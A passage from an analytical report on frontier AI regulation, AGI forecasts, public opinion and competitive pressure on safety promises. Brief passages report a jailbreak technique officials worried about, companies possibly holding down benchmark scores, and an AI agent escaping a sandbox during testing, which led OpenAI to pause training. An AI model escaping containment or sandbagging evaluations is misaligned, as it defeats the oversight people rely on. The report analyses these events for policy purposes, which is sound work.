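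In October he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", as Kanchwala reports. According to 澎湃新闻, he argued that laws written before people understand a technology will almost certainly be wrong. But a week earlier he had warned a conference in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards, according to a report Kanchwala cites.

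Hassabis could consistently support the July plan, which relied on tests that experts could revise every few months, and oppose a detailed statute. But if AGI is two to three years away, legislators who wait until the technology is well understood may still be waiting when it arrives. The July plan addressed this by starting the tests at once and making them compulsory when they worked. The accounts of the October interview mention no point at which rules should become compulsory, so opponents of any binding rule can easily quote his remark.

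Amodei would go further and create an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Both men now accept that the government should be able to keep a model off the market, and they differ mainly over who would make that decision.

Under Hassabis's plan, a model would count as "frontier" if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks. High scores announced at a model's launch would then be strong evidence that the rules apply to it. Some companies might hold down their models' scores to avoid the rules, but Hassabis expects companies to seek high scores because he thinks the frontier label would carry prestige.

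### California's SB 53

California and the European Union use training computation to set thresholds for regulating AI models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law also requires reports of serious safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns.

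A forecast by Anthropic reached SB 53 indirectly, through an expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The findings at the start of SB 53 endorse the group's principles. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), argued that evidence of severe risks was growing, and relied partly on what the companies had published. It quoted Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave a "substantial probability" that the next model would need level-three safeguards, and cited OpenAI's ratings of its own models' risks.

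The forecast covered one product over a few months and had come true by the time the report appeared. SB 53's provisions don't depend on when AGI arrives. The report also drew on much other evidence, so its citation of the forecast doesn't show that any legislator would have voted differently without it.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to accept compliance with the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government instead of separate state requirements. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill.

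### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds this threshold but not California's. The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed it, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe.

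The code requires signatories to produce their own forecasts and does not include any executive's date for AGI. A company must divide each major risk into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do. It must then estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has already reached. The company submits this estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, to the EU's AI Office as part of its safety framework.

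Forecasts of this kind are better than most made in interviews, because they concern a defined capability and a regulator can later compare them with the result. The public will see little of them, since companies only have to publish summaries, and only where that helps to manage the risks. If a chief executive told investors one date and the AI Office another, outsiders would probably not find out.

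### The American order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Two months later Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a blog post by binarybreakaway (2026), traces the order to Anthropic's claims. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, by the law firm King & Spalding, more cautiously places it after "heightened attention" to such models' cyber abilities.

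The timing makes a connection likely, but the text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* doesn't establish one. It names no company or model, contains no forecast, and refers only to "new national security considerations" that come with advanced AI. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models the document covers.

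Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model "to other trusted partners". The first outside partners may get a model weeks before the public does, although press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order also bars its own use to create a mandatory licence. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

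Industry's influence is easiest to see in the executive order's 30-day period. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump was due to sign a version on May 21 but called it off, reportedly after calls from technology executives and David Sacks, his former AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump said he called it off because he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Companies had been making that argument since at least their 2025 submissions.

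### The letter that switched off two models

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company shut off both models for everyone to ensure it complied. The law firm Mayer Brown's note *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

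Reports of Lutnick's letter to Anthropic seem to conflict. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models. But *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Most likely, he named the danger, as export law requires, without giving evidence for it.

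Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had said publicly in April that Mythos was exceptionally dangerous, and it now had to argue that what officials had seen was ordinary. Both claims could be true because they concerned different abilities, but officials who had believed the first had some reason to be wary of the second.

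S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he cited CAISI. He wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Members of Congress wrote to ask who could restore access and whether other developers would get similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

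The letter names Anthropic's two models, and Harvard Law Review quotes the passage that requires a licence for them. No published account quotes a company's forecast or capability claim from the letter. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials weren't seriously frightened by the model and were continuing their feud with Anthropic over military use.

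Lutnick let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26, after Anthropic addressed the risks that concerned him (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He lifted the remaining controls days later, once Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and cooperate with the government, DW reports.

OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to customers the government had vetted, but said this shouldn't become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). By mid-July, officials were deciding which organisations got early access to new models, two people told CNBC, though a White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret (Center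 for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still couldn't establish which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### What the reviews of GPT-6 Astra certified

Astra was an early test of these arrangements. When OpenAI launched the model on September 3, Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed it and requested no changes. In the same briefing he welcomed them to the AGI era, so a casual reader might have thought that officials had endorsed both the model's safety and the claim about AGI.

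Officials had not certified that Astra was AGI or that it was safe. The June order provides for tests of cyber capabilities, but it has no procedure for deciding whether a model is AGI and creates no certificate of safety. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell which tests officials ran or what result would have led them to object. Constantin reports that OpenAI itself concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in both versions it released. That officials had no changes to request therefore doesn't mean they found the underlying model harmless.

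The EU didn't approve Astra either. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the computation threshold, and signatories of the code must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time of launch. But as Constantin points out, the Commission can evaluate a model itself only after the model is on the market. It can then demand access, order changes and impose fines. So a European launch shows that the company believes it complies, and the Commission can later disagree.

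### Regulatory capture and the need for expertise

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. George Stigler gave the classic account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), in which established companies welcome rules that keep competitors out. Critics described Altman's 2023 licensing proposal as regulatory capture because OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a start-up could.

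Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, and nine described companies controlling what information officials get. Their main fear was that this influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or the wrong priorities. The study shows what informed people believe about influence, but doesn't measure how much any policy changed.

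Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had dedicated workshops with the drafters of the EU code, while other participants had less chance to take part. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, but the unequal access is on record.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). To prove capture, a critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry worked to cause this shift. The cut from 90 days to 30 partly meets this standard, since companies wanted a shorter review and pressed for one. But outsiders cannot judge whether the public lost anything, because that depends on how long a useful test takes, and the benchmark is classified. The export-control letter does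 not fit the theory well, since a captured regulator would be very unlikely to have shut down one of the industry's best products overnight.

The usual reply is that governments can't regulate frontier models without help from the people who build them. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) partly supports this. It argues that auditors who can only send a model questions will miss problems they could find with access to its parameters and training records. Only the developer has these. The argument strongly supports requiring companies to hand over information, but it gives much less support for letting them choose what to hand over or draft the rules.

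Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by doing research and drafting that those legislators' offices lack the staff to do. If so, Anthropic's expertise makes legislators who support testing more effective, and OpenAI's does the same for those who oppose state laws, but neither company changes many legislators' minds.

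Hassabis's plan tries to deal with both problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* argues that the plan avoids the charge of capture because it exempts start-ups and academics whose models are below the frontier. But a newcomer that caught up with Google would lose that exemption and have to pass tests that Google had helped to design and pay for. Hassabis does want the testing body to have a board with an independent majority. He also wants it eventually to write secret tests without the laboratories, and how quickly it could do so would matter more than the exemption.

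Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that voluntary reports from AI companies have proved insufficient, and wants compulsory reporting of serious incidents, with power to investigate them. Such powers would let governments use the companies' knowledge without relying on their goodwill. They would also be more useful than another forecast, because an official who can inspect a laboratory's current systems has less need to guess which executive's prediction for 2028 is right.

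## How statements reach the public

Officials can ask a laboratory to let them test a model, but most people learn about AGI from news reports, social media and their own use of chatbots. A forecast changes a little between an interview and a headline. It is much harder to show that forecasts affect what people believe, and the few relevant experiments suggest that the date in a forecast matters less than one might expect.

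### How news sites retold "two to three years"

Hassabis gave his AGI forecast in an October interview with the Wall Street Journal, which was part of the newspaper's annual awards for innovators. He also talked about physics, medicine and bringing AGI into the world safely. Within days, news sites in several languages reported the forecast as a separate story. *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (Hunt, 2026) was an early example, and 24matins covered the forecast in French in *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor* (Dobler, 2026) combined it with advice for German companies on deadlines under the EU's AI Act, although those deadlines don't depend on when AGI arrives.

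The table translates the most prominent wording in six of these articles.

| Source | October 2026 | Prominent wording | What happened to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 21 | "cuts AGI timeline to two to three years" | kept |
| Kanchwala | 22 | "now expects AGI within three years" | only the later end |
| 澎湃新闻 | 22 | AGI may appear within two years | only the earlier end |
| 24matins | 23 | AGI as early as 2028 | only the earlier end |
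| Dobler | 24 | moves forecast up to two to three years | kept |
| 程 | 25 | AGI "will fully arrive" within two to three years | kept, but sounds more certain |

The wording from 澎湃新闻 comes from the page's description, a short text that search engines and social networks can show under a link. The article's headline gives the full range. The description also presents computing power as the remaining bottleneck, a point Hassabis had made in April. 程 put the stronger sentence in quotation marks at the top of the article, where a reader would take it for Hassabis's own words.

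Earlier headlines had also shortened Hassabis's forecasts. In March 2025, when he was giving AGI five to ten years, Fortune wrote in a headline that "humans have just over 5 years before AI will outsmart them". That June, Wilkins wrote a headline about colonizing the galaxy "starting in five years" and left out the 50 percent chance that Hassabis attached to AGI. These are too few examples to measure a bias, but editors have an obvious reason to prefer the nearer date.

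The changes to the date are small, a year at most for the October forecast, and matter less than the missing definition. None of the six headlines includes Hassabis's definition, a system with every cognitive ability of the human mind, so a reader might imagine anything from a better chatbot to a machine that takes every job. Several of the articles, including Kanchwala's, give the definition further down, and InternetUA includes what Hassabis thinks today's models lack.

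S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues studied more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links for *Sharing without Clicking on News in Social Media* (2024) and found that people had shared about three-quarters of the links without opening them. The data end in 2020 and aren't about AI, but people probably share AI forecasts in much the same way.

### When people expect human-level AI

Surveys rarely ask the public when it expects advanced AI, and the answers depend heavily on the question. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, reported in *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* that the public expected advanced AI sooner than prediction markets and expert surveys suggested. The markets and expert surveys used more specific definitions, so some of the difference may come from people having different kinds of AI in mind.

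*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, used a stricter description. It asked 1,026 people in 2024 whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Just over a quarter expected this, and they tended to think it was more than 20 years away. Only about one in four of the people invited took part, and they answered before the advances of 2025 and 2026.

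In March 2026, a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Their answer doesn't show what date, if any, they now have in mind.

### How worried people are

The evidence on worry is much better. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports answers to a question Pew has asked repeatedly since 2021, about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest survey, in June 2026, sampled 3,488 American adults. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

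| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |

Most of the overall increase in worry came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT spread. Since then, only the youngest adults have become much more worried. Jobs are a likely reason, as 73 percent of this group now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024.

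Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. But YouGov (2026) found that 63 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026.

Majorities also think AI is moving too fast. The share was 59 percent in a January 2026 Fox News poll of voters (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026), and 64 percent in an October AP-NORC poll (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The three pollsters use different samples and questions, so the differences may not reflect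 changes in opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

People can also worry about AI without making it a priority. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, points out that AI was not yet among the 20 issues Americans considered most important.

### How far people trust AI companies

In the Gallup survey, 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30 to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent.

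That question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops. Anthropic asked specifically about AI companies in its own survey. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 percent of Americans trusted these companies to make decisions about the technology, compared with 43 percent for independent experts. The result is a little more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic, which paid for the survey.

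Neither question measures whether people believe what executives say about AGI. Someone who thinks Altman shouldn't decide how society uses AI could still believe AGI is close, and might be more alarmed as a result.

### Why surveys can't show what caused the worry

The 2023 jump in concern came soon after ChatGPT's release, while executives were also issuing warnings. In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People were trying the product, reading the warnings and seeing far more news about AI in the same few months, so an annual survey can't separate these causes.

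Between the 2025 and 2026 Pew surveys, Hassabis and others said that AGI was getting closer, while concern about AI among all adults rose by two percentage points, too little to distinguish from sampling error. This is evidence against forecasts having a large effect on public concern, but it isn't conclusive, because concern might have fallen without them or most people might never have heard them.

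When news breaks in the middle of a survey, researchers can sometimes measure its effect better by comparing people who answered before and after it. Pew narrowly missed this opportunity. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a survey of 5,273 adults that ran from October 12 to 18, ending three days before Hunt's article about Hassabis.

Even a well-timed survey would probably have missed the effect of the interview. With half the sample on each side, the margin of error on the difference would be at least 2.7 percentage points. If one person in ten heard the forecast and one in ten of those changed their answer, the overall figure would move by

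0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one percentage point.

### Experiments with forecasts and warnings

An experiment avoids this problem because researchers decide at random who reads the statement. Few such experiments exist. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, came closest to testing a forecast like Hassabis's. They assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read a text predicting job losses from "transformative AI" by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

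The nearer dates generally didn't make people more worried about jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts increased concern about unemployment but didn't measurably change policy preferences.

The study could have missed a modest effect. If its four groups were equal, each had about 610 people, and on a yes-or-no question the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be

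1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 610) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. But the dates in the texts were up to 34 years apart, while Hassabis moved his by little more than a year between June and October 2026. It would be surprising if his much smaller change had a larger effect.

Statements about how AI will affect people's lives seem to have more influence than dates. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictitious politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Of those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised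 it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Each statement also promised policies to match its prediction, so it's unclear whether the prediction or the policies persuaded people. None of the statements mobilised people, and the optimistic and balanced ones made them about three points less willing to sign a petition. Nearly 43 percent of all participants said they would sign one, but only about 3 percent did.

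Less rigorous studies have found larger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 percent. But they had chosen to attend, and the study had no comparison group. The few experts in the audience either lowered their estimates or left them unchanged. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that short readings about AI risk didn't significantly change the beliefs of people with training or work experience in machine learning.

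No published experiment appears to have shown people a real AGI forecast from the leader of an AI lab and measured its effect. A good experiment would give everyone the same forecast but attribute it to Hassabis for some and to an independent scientist for others. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did this with other topics in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951). Students changed their minds more when they thought an article came from a trustworthy source, but four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Later researchers found this pattern only under some conditions. Still, people who distrust AI companies may remember a forecast of "two to three years" after they have forgotten who made it.

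### What people learn from using AI

People can also judge AI by trying it. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used it at work and 18 percent among those who didn't.

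Among AI users, fear of job loss was 3.2 percentage points higher with ten more hours of use a week, even when comparing people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Workers who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid, and those who used it for writing less so. Hartley and colleagues conclude that people learn what AI can do by watching it do their work. They found no significant rise in layoffs or fall in job postings in the most exposed occupations, so actual job losses do not explain the fear well.

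But perhaps workers who were already afraid used AI more to keep up. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) avoided that problem by randomly assigning people to use generative AI in an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Using it didn't make them feel more at risk, and it improved their attitudes towards the technology. The two results may be compatible, since a brief trial in 2024 is very different from watching a newer model write one's code for months.

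Hassabis seems to agree that experience persuades people better than argument. According to 程, he thinks the best way to win the public over is for AI to cure major diseases. LeoDex reports that nearly half of the respondents to Anthropic's survey put curing cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three wishes for AI, which gives his view some support.

### When people act on a forecast

Mads Borup, Nik Brown and colleagues argued in *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006) that a forecast can matter without changing many opinions if the right people act on it. When researchers and investors believe a promise about a technology, they put work and money into it, which makes success more likely and obliges the developers to deliver. Belief in AGI could work this way by helping laboratories pay for chips and recruit staff.

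Borup and colleagues also discuss the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's observation that people close to a technology are often less certain about it than people a few steps away. The reports of Hassabis's interview fit this pattern fairly well, since he listed abilities that today's models still lack, but most readers of the headlines saw only a date.

A forecast that AI will soon do a job could discourage students from training for it. Someone who began a four-year degree in autumn 2026 would finish in 2030, after the dates Hassabis gave. There is a precedent in radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should "stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019), Bo Gong and colleagues reported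 that a sixth of the surveyed students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. It is not known how many of them had heard of Hinton's remark, but the profession they avoided was still short of staff in 2025.

Experimental evidence gives less reason to expect people to change careers. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh found that American workers who feared automation were much more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. But telling workers how likely jobs like theirs were to be automated changed only how much tax and government support they wanted, not their career plans. Much of the link between fear and career plans may therefore reflect other differences between anxious and confident workers.

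Public distrust limits how many people will plan their lives around an executive's forecast, but does much less to stop the forecast from becoming self-fulfilling. In a February 2026 YouGov poll, 54 percent of Americans said companies were investing too much in AI. The companies went on to spend far more that year, because their executives, lenders and shareholders decided how much to spend.

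## How competition affects safety promises

A company that expects AGI within a few years has a lot to gain by getting there first, and each month of safety testing gives its rivals time to catch up or move ahead. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have all promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but each has also described in writing circumstances in which competition could change what it does.

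### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up to win a race to build the first very powerful AI. There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

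score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. Suppose first that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that both have chosen the same safety s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2, and winning is worth s. But it had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Its net gain is

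ε × s/2 − ε/2

This is never positive, because s can't exceed 1. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own capability, the best safety level for a team with capability x is s = x/2. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by taking risks. The more capable team still wins. The higher of the two capabilities averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

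If both teams know both capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead. With a lead of less than 1, it can therefore choose a level of safety equal to its lead. A team with capability 1.5 facing one with 1.2 would choose a safety level of 0.3, leaving a 70 percent chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 percent.

The same formulas give the risk of disaster for less hostile teams and for a third competitor, with μ still at 2:

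| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Three teams, e = 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

The percentages depend on arbitrary units, so only the direction of the differences matters. Less enmity makes the race safer, and a third team makes it more dangerous here. Knowing more about capability raises the risk in all three rows, but Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

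### Where the three companies differ from the model

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic release new AI models every month or two, and a company can come second and still earn billions of dollars, whereas the theoretical model of the race has one finish line and one winner. This weakens the pressure to cut corners on any single release, but the pressure may return if one company thinks it is about to automate AI research and leave the others behind.

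Google loses less from Anthropic's success than from OpenAI's, because it owns about 13 percent of Anthropic and rents it chips.

The model also treats safety only as a disadvantage to developers. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety to make a product that works in the real world. A business won't give an agent access to its files if the agent might delete them. Competition for customers therefore rewards some kinds of safety, but probably not the kinds that mostly benefit people other than the customers, such as preventing a model from helping with a biological attack.

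Models of the race differ on who suffers when something goes wrong. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the race model affects every firm equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that the risk falls only on the team that ignored safety, and adds the length of the race as a factor. Real accidents can be of either kind. A leak of customers' data mostly hurts the company responsible, while an engineered pandemic would hurt everyone.

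*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a newer model in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe is, rather than slowing down once the danger is big enough. If a company expects its rival to go ahead anyway, holding back leaves it exposed to much the same disaster and means giving up the prize.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's interest. People who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. The second point matters most, because OpenAI could gain by slowing down first if Anthropic would then slow down too, but would only fall behind if Anthropic kept racing.

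### What each company may do if a rival goes ahead

The companies make their main written promises in their safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes these as guidelines in which a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without enough safeguards. All three companies have also written about what happens if another developer builds a model with such capabilities but without those safeguards.

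| Company and date | What it may do | Limits it sets itself |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | make its adoption of the framework depend on what others do | none specific to this case |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | lower the safeguards it requires | confirm the rival's move, announce the change, add no meaningful risk, stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | continue development when rivals have weaker protections | publish regular risk reports; consider a delay if it leads the race and the danger is significant |

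Google's wording is the loosest. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It argued that some precautions do society little good unless every developer takes them. For example, protecting one company's model weights does little good if a thief can steal a less careful company's. Google didn't specify how many other developers would have to adopt similar protocols, or whether it would tell anyone before departing from its own.

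OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, when it rewrote its Preparedness Framework. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". One company's adjustment can trigger another's, so without this condition standards could fall to the level of the least careful company. If every company promised to stay somewhat safer than that one, standards would fall but stop above its level.

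Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, let it loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. In October 2024, Anthropic added that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

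In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise, which was to stop training more capable models if it couldn't show that its safeguards were adequate. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is direct evidence that competition weakened a safety promise, because the company itself gave competition as a reason.

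Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer study the best models. This is reasonable, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and most do. The argument also gives Anthropic the least reason to stop when the race is closest, which is when the race model predicts the most danger.

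OpenAI made a much stronger promise in its 2018 charter. It said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Google DeepMind could be near that point if Hassabis's October forecast is right, but OpenAI would have to agree with his timeline and consider DeepMind's values compatible. OpenAI's *Our principles* is vaguer. It says the company expects periods when it will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before proceeding.

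### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card or any other safety report. It called the release experimental, although within days anyone could use the model for free. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card on April 16 and a more detailed one on April 28.

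Google and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about how they assess dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders such as governments take part. On August 29, 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking that promise in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for safety reports.

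Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul. It said that its models, Gemini 2.5 among them, undergo rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute.

The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing a report on each model, so Google could claim to have complied with its wording. But the parliamentarians had the better argument about its purpose, because a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether to use a model. If a company can call a product "experimental" when it is open to everyone, it can postpone its report for as long as it likes.

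No public evidence shows that Google published late because of competition, or that it skipped any tests. But it was releasing models unusually quickly at the time. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was hurrying too, giving testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Google published Gemini 3's model card the same day it released the model that November, so the criticism may have had some effect.

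### Two times OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra for more safety testing before launching it on September 3, 2026. According to Outlook Business, OpenAI's assessment found a significant increase in the model's cybersecurity capabilities, and the company strengthened safeguards and monitoring. The delay probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have in another year, because Google had no new flagship model that summer.

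Later that month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI is the only source for that claim, and it released GPT-6.1 Sol around the end of September and GPT-6.2 in November. But it paused without any guarantee that Google or Anthropic would do the same, which suggests that it cared about more than winning.

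### When competition helps

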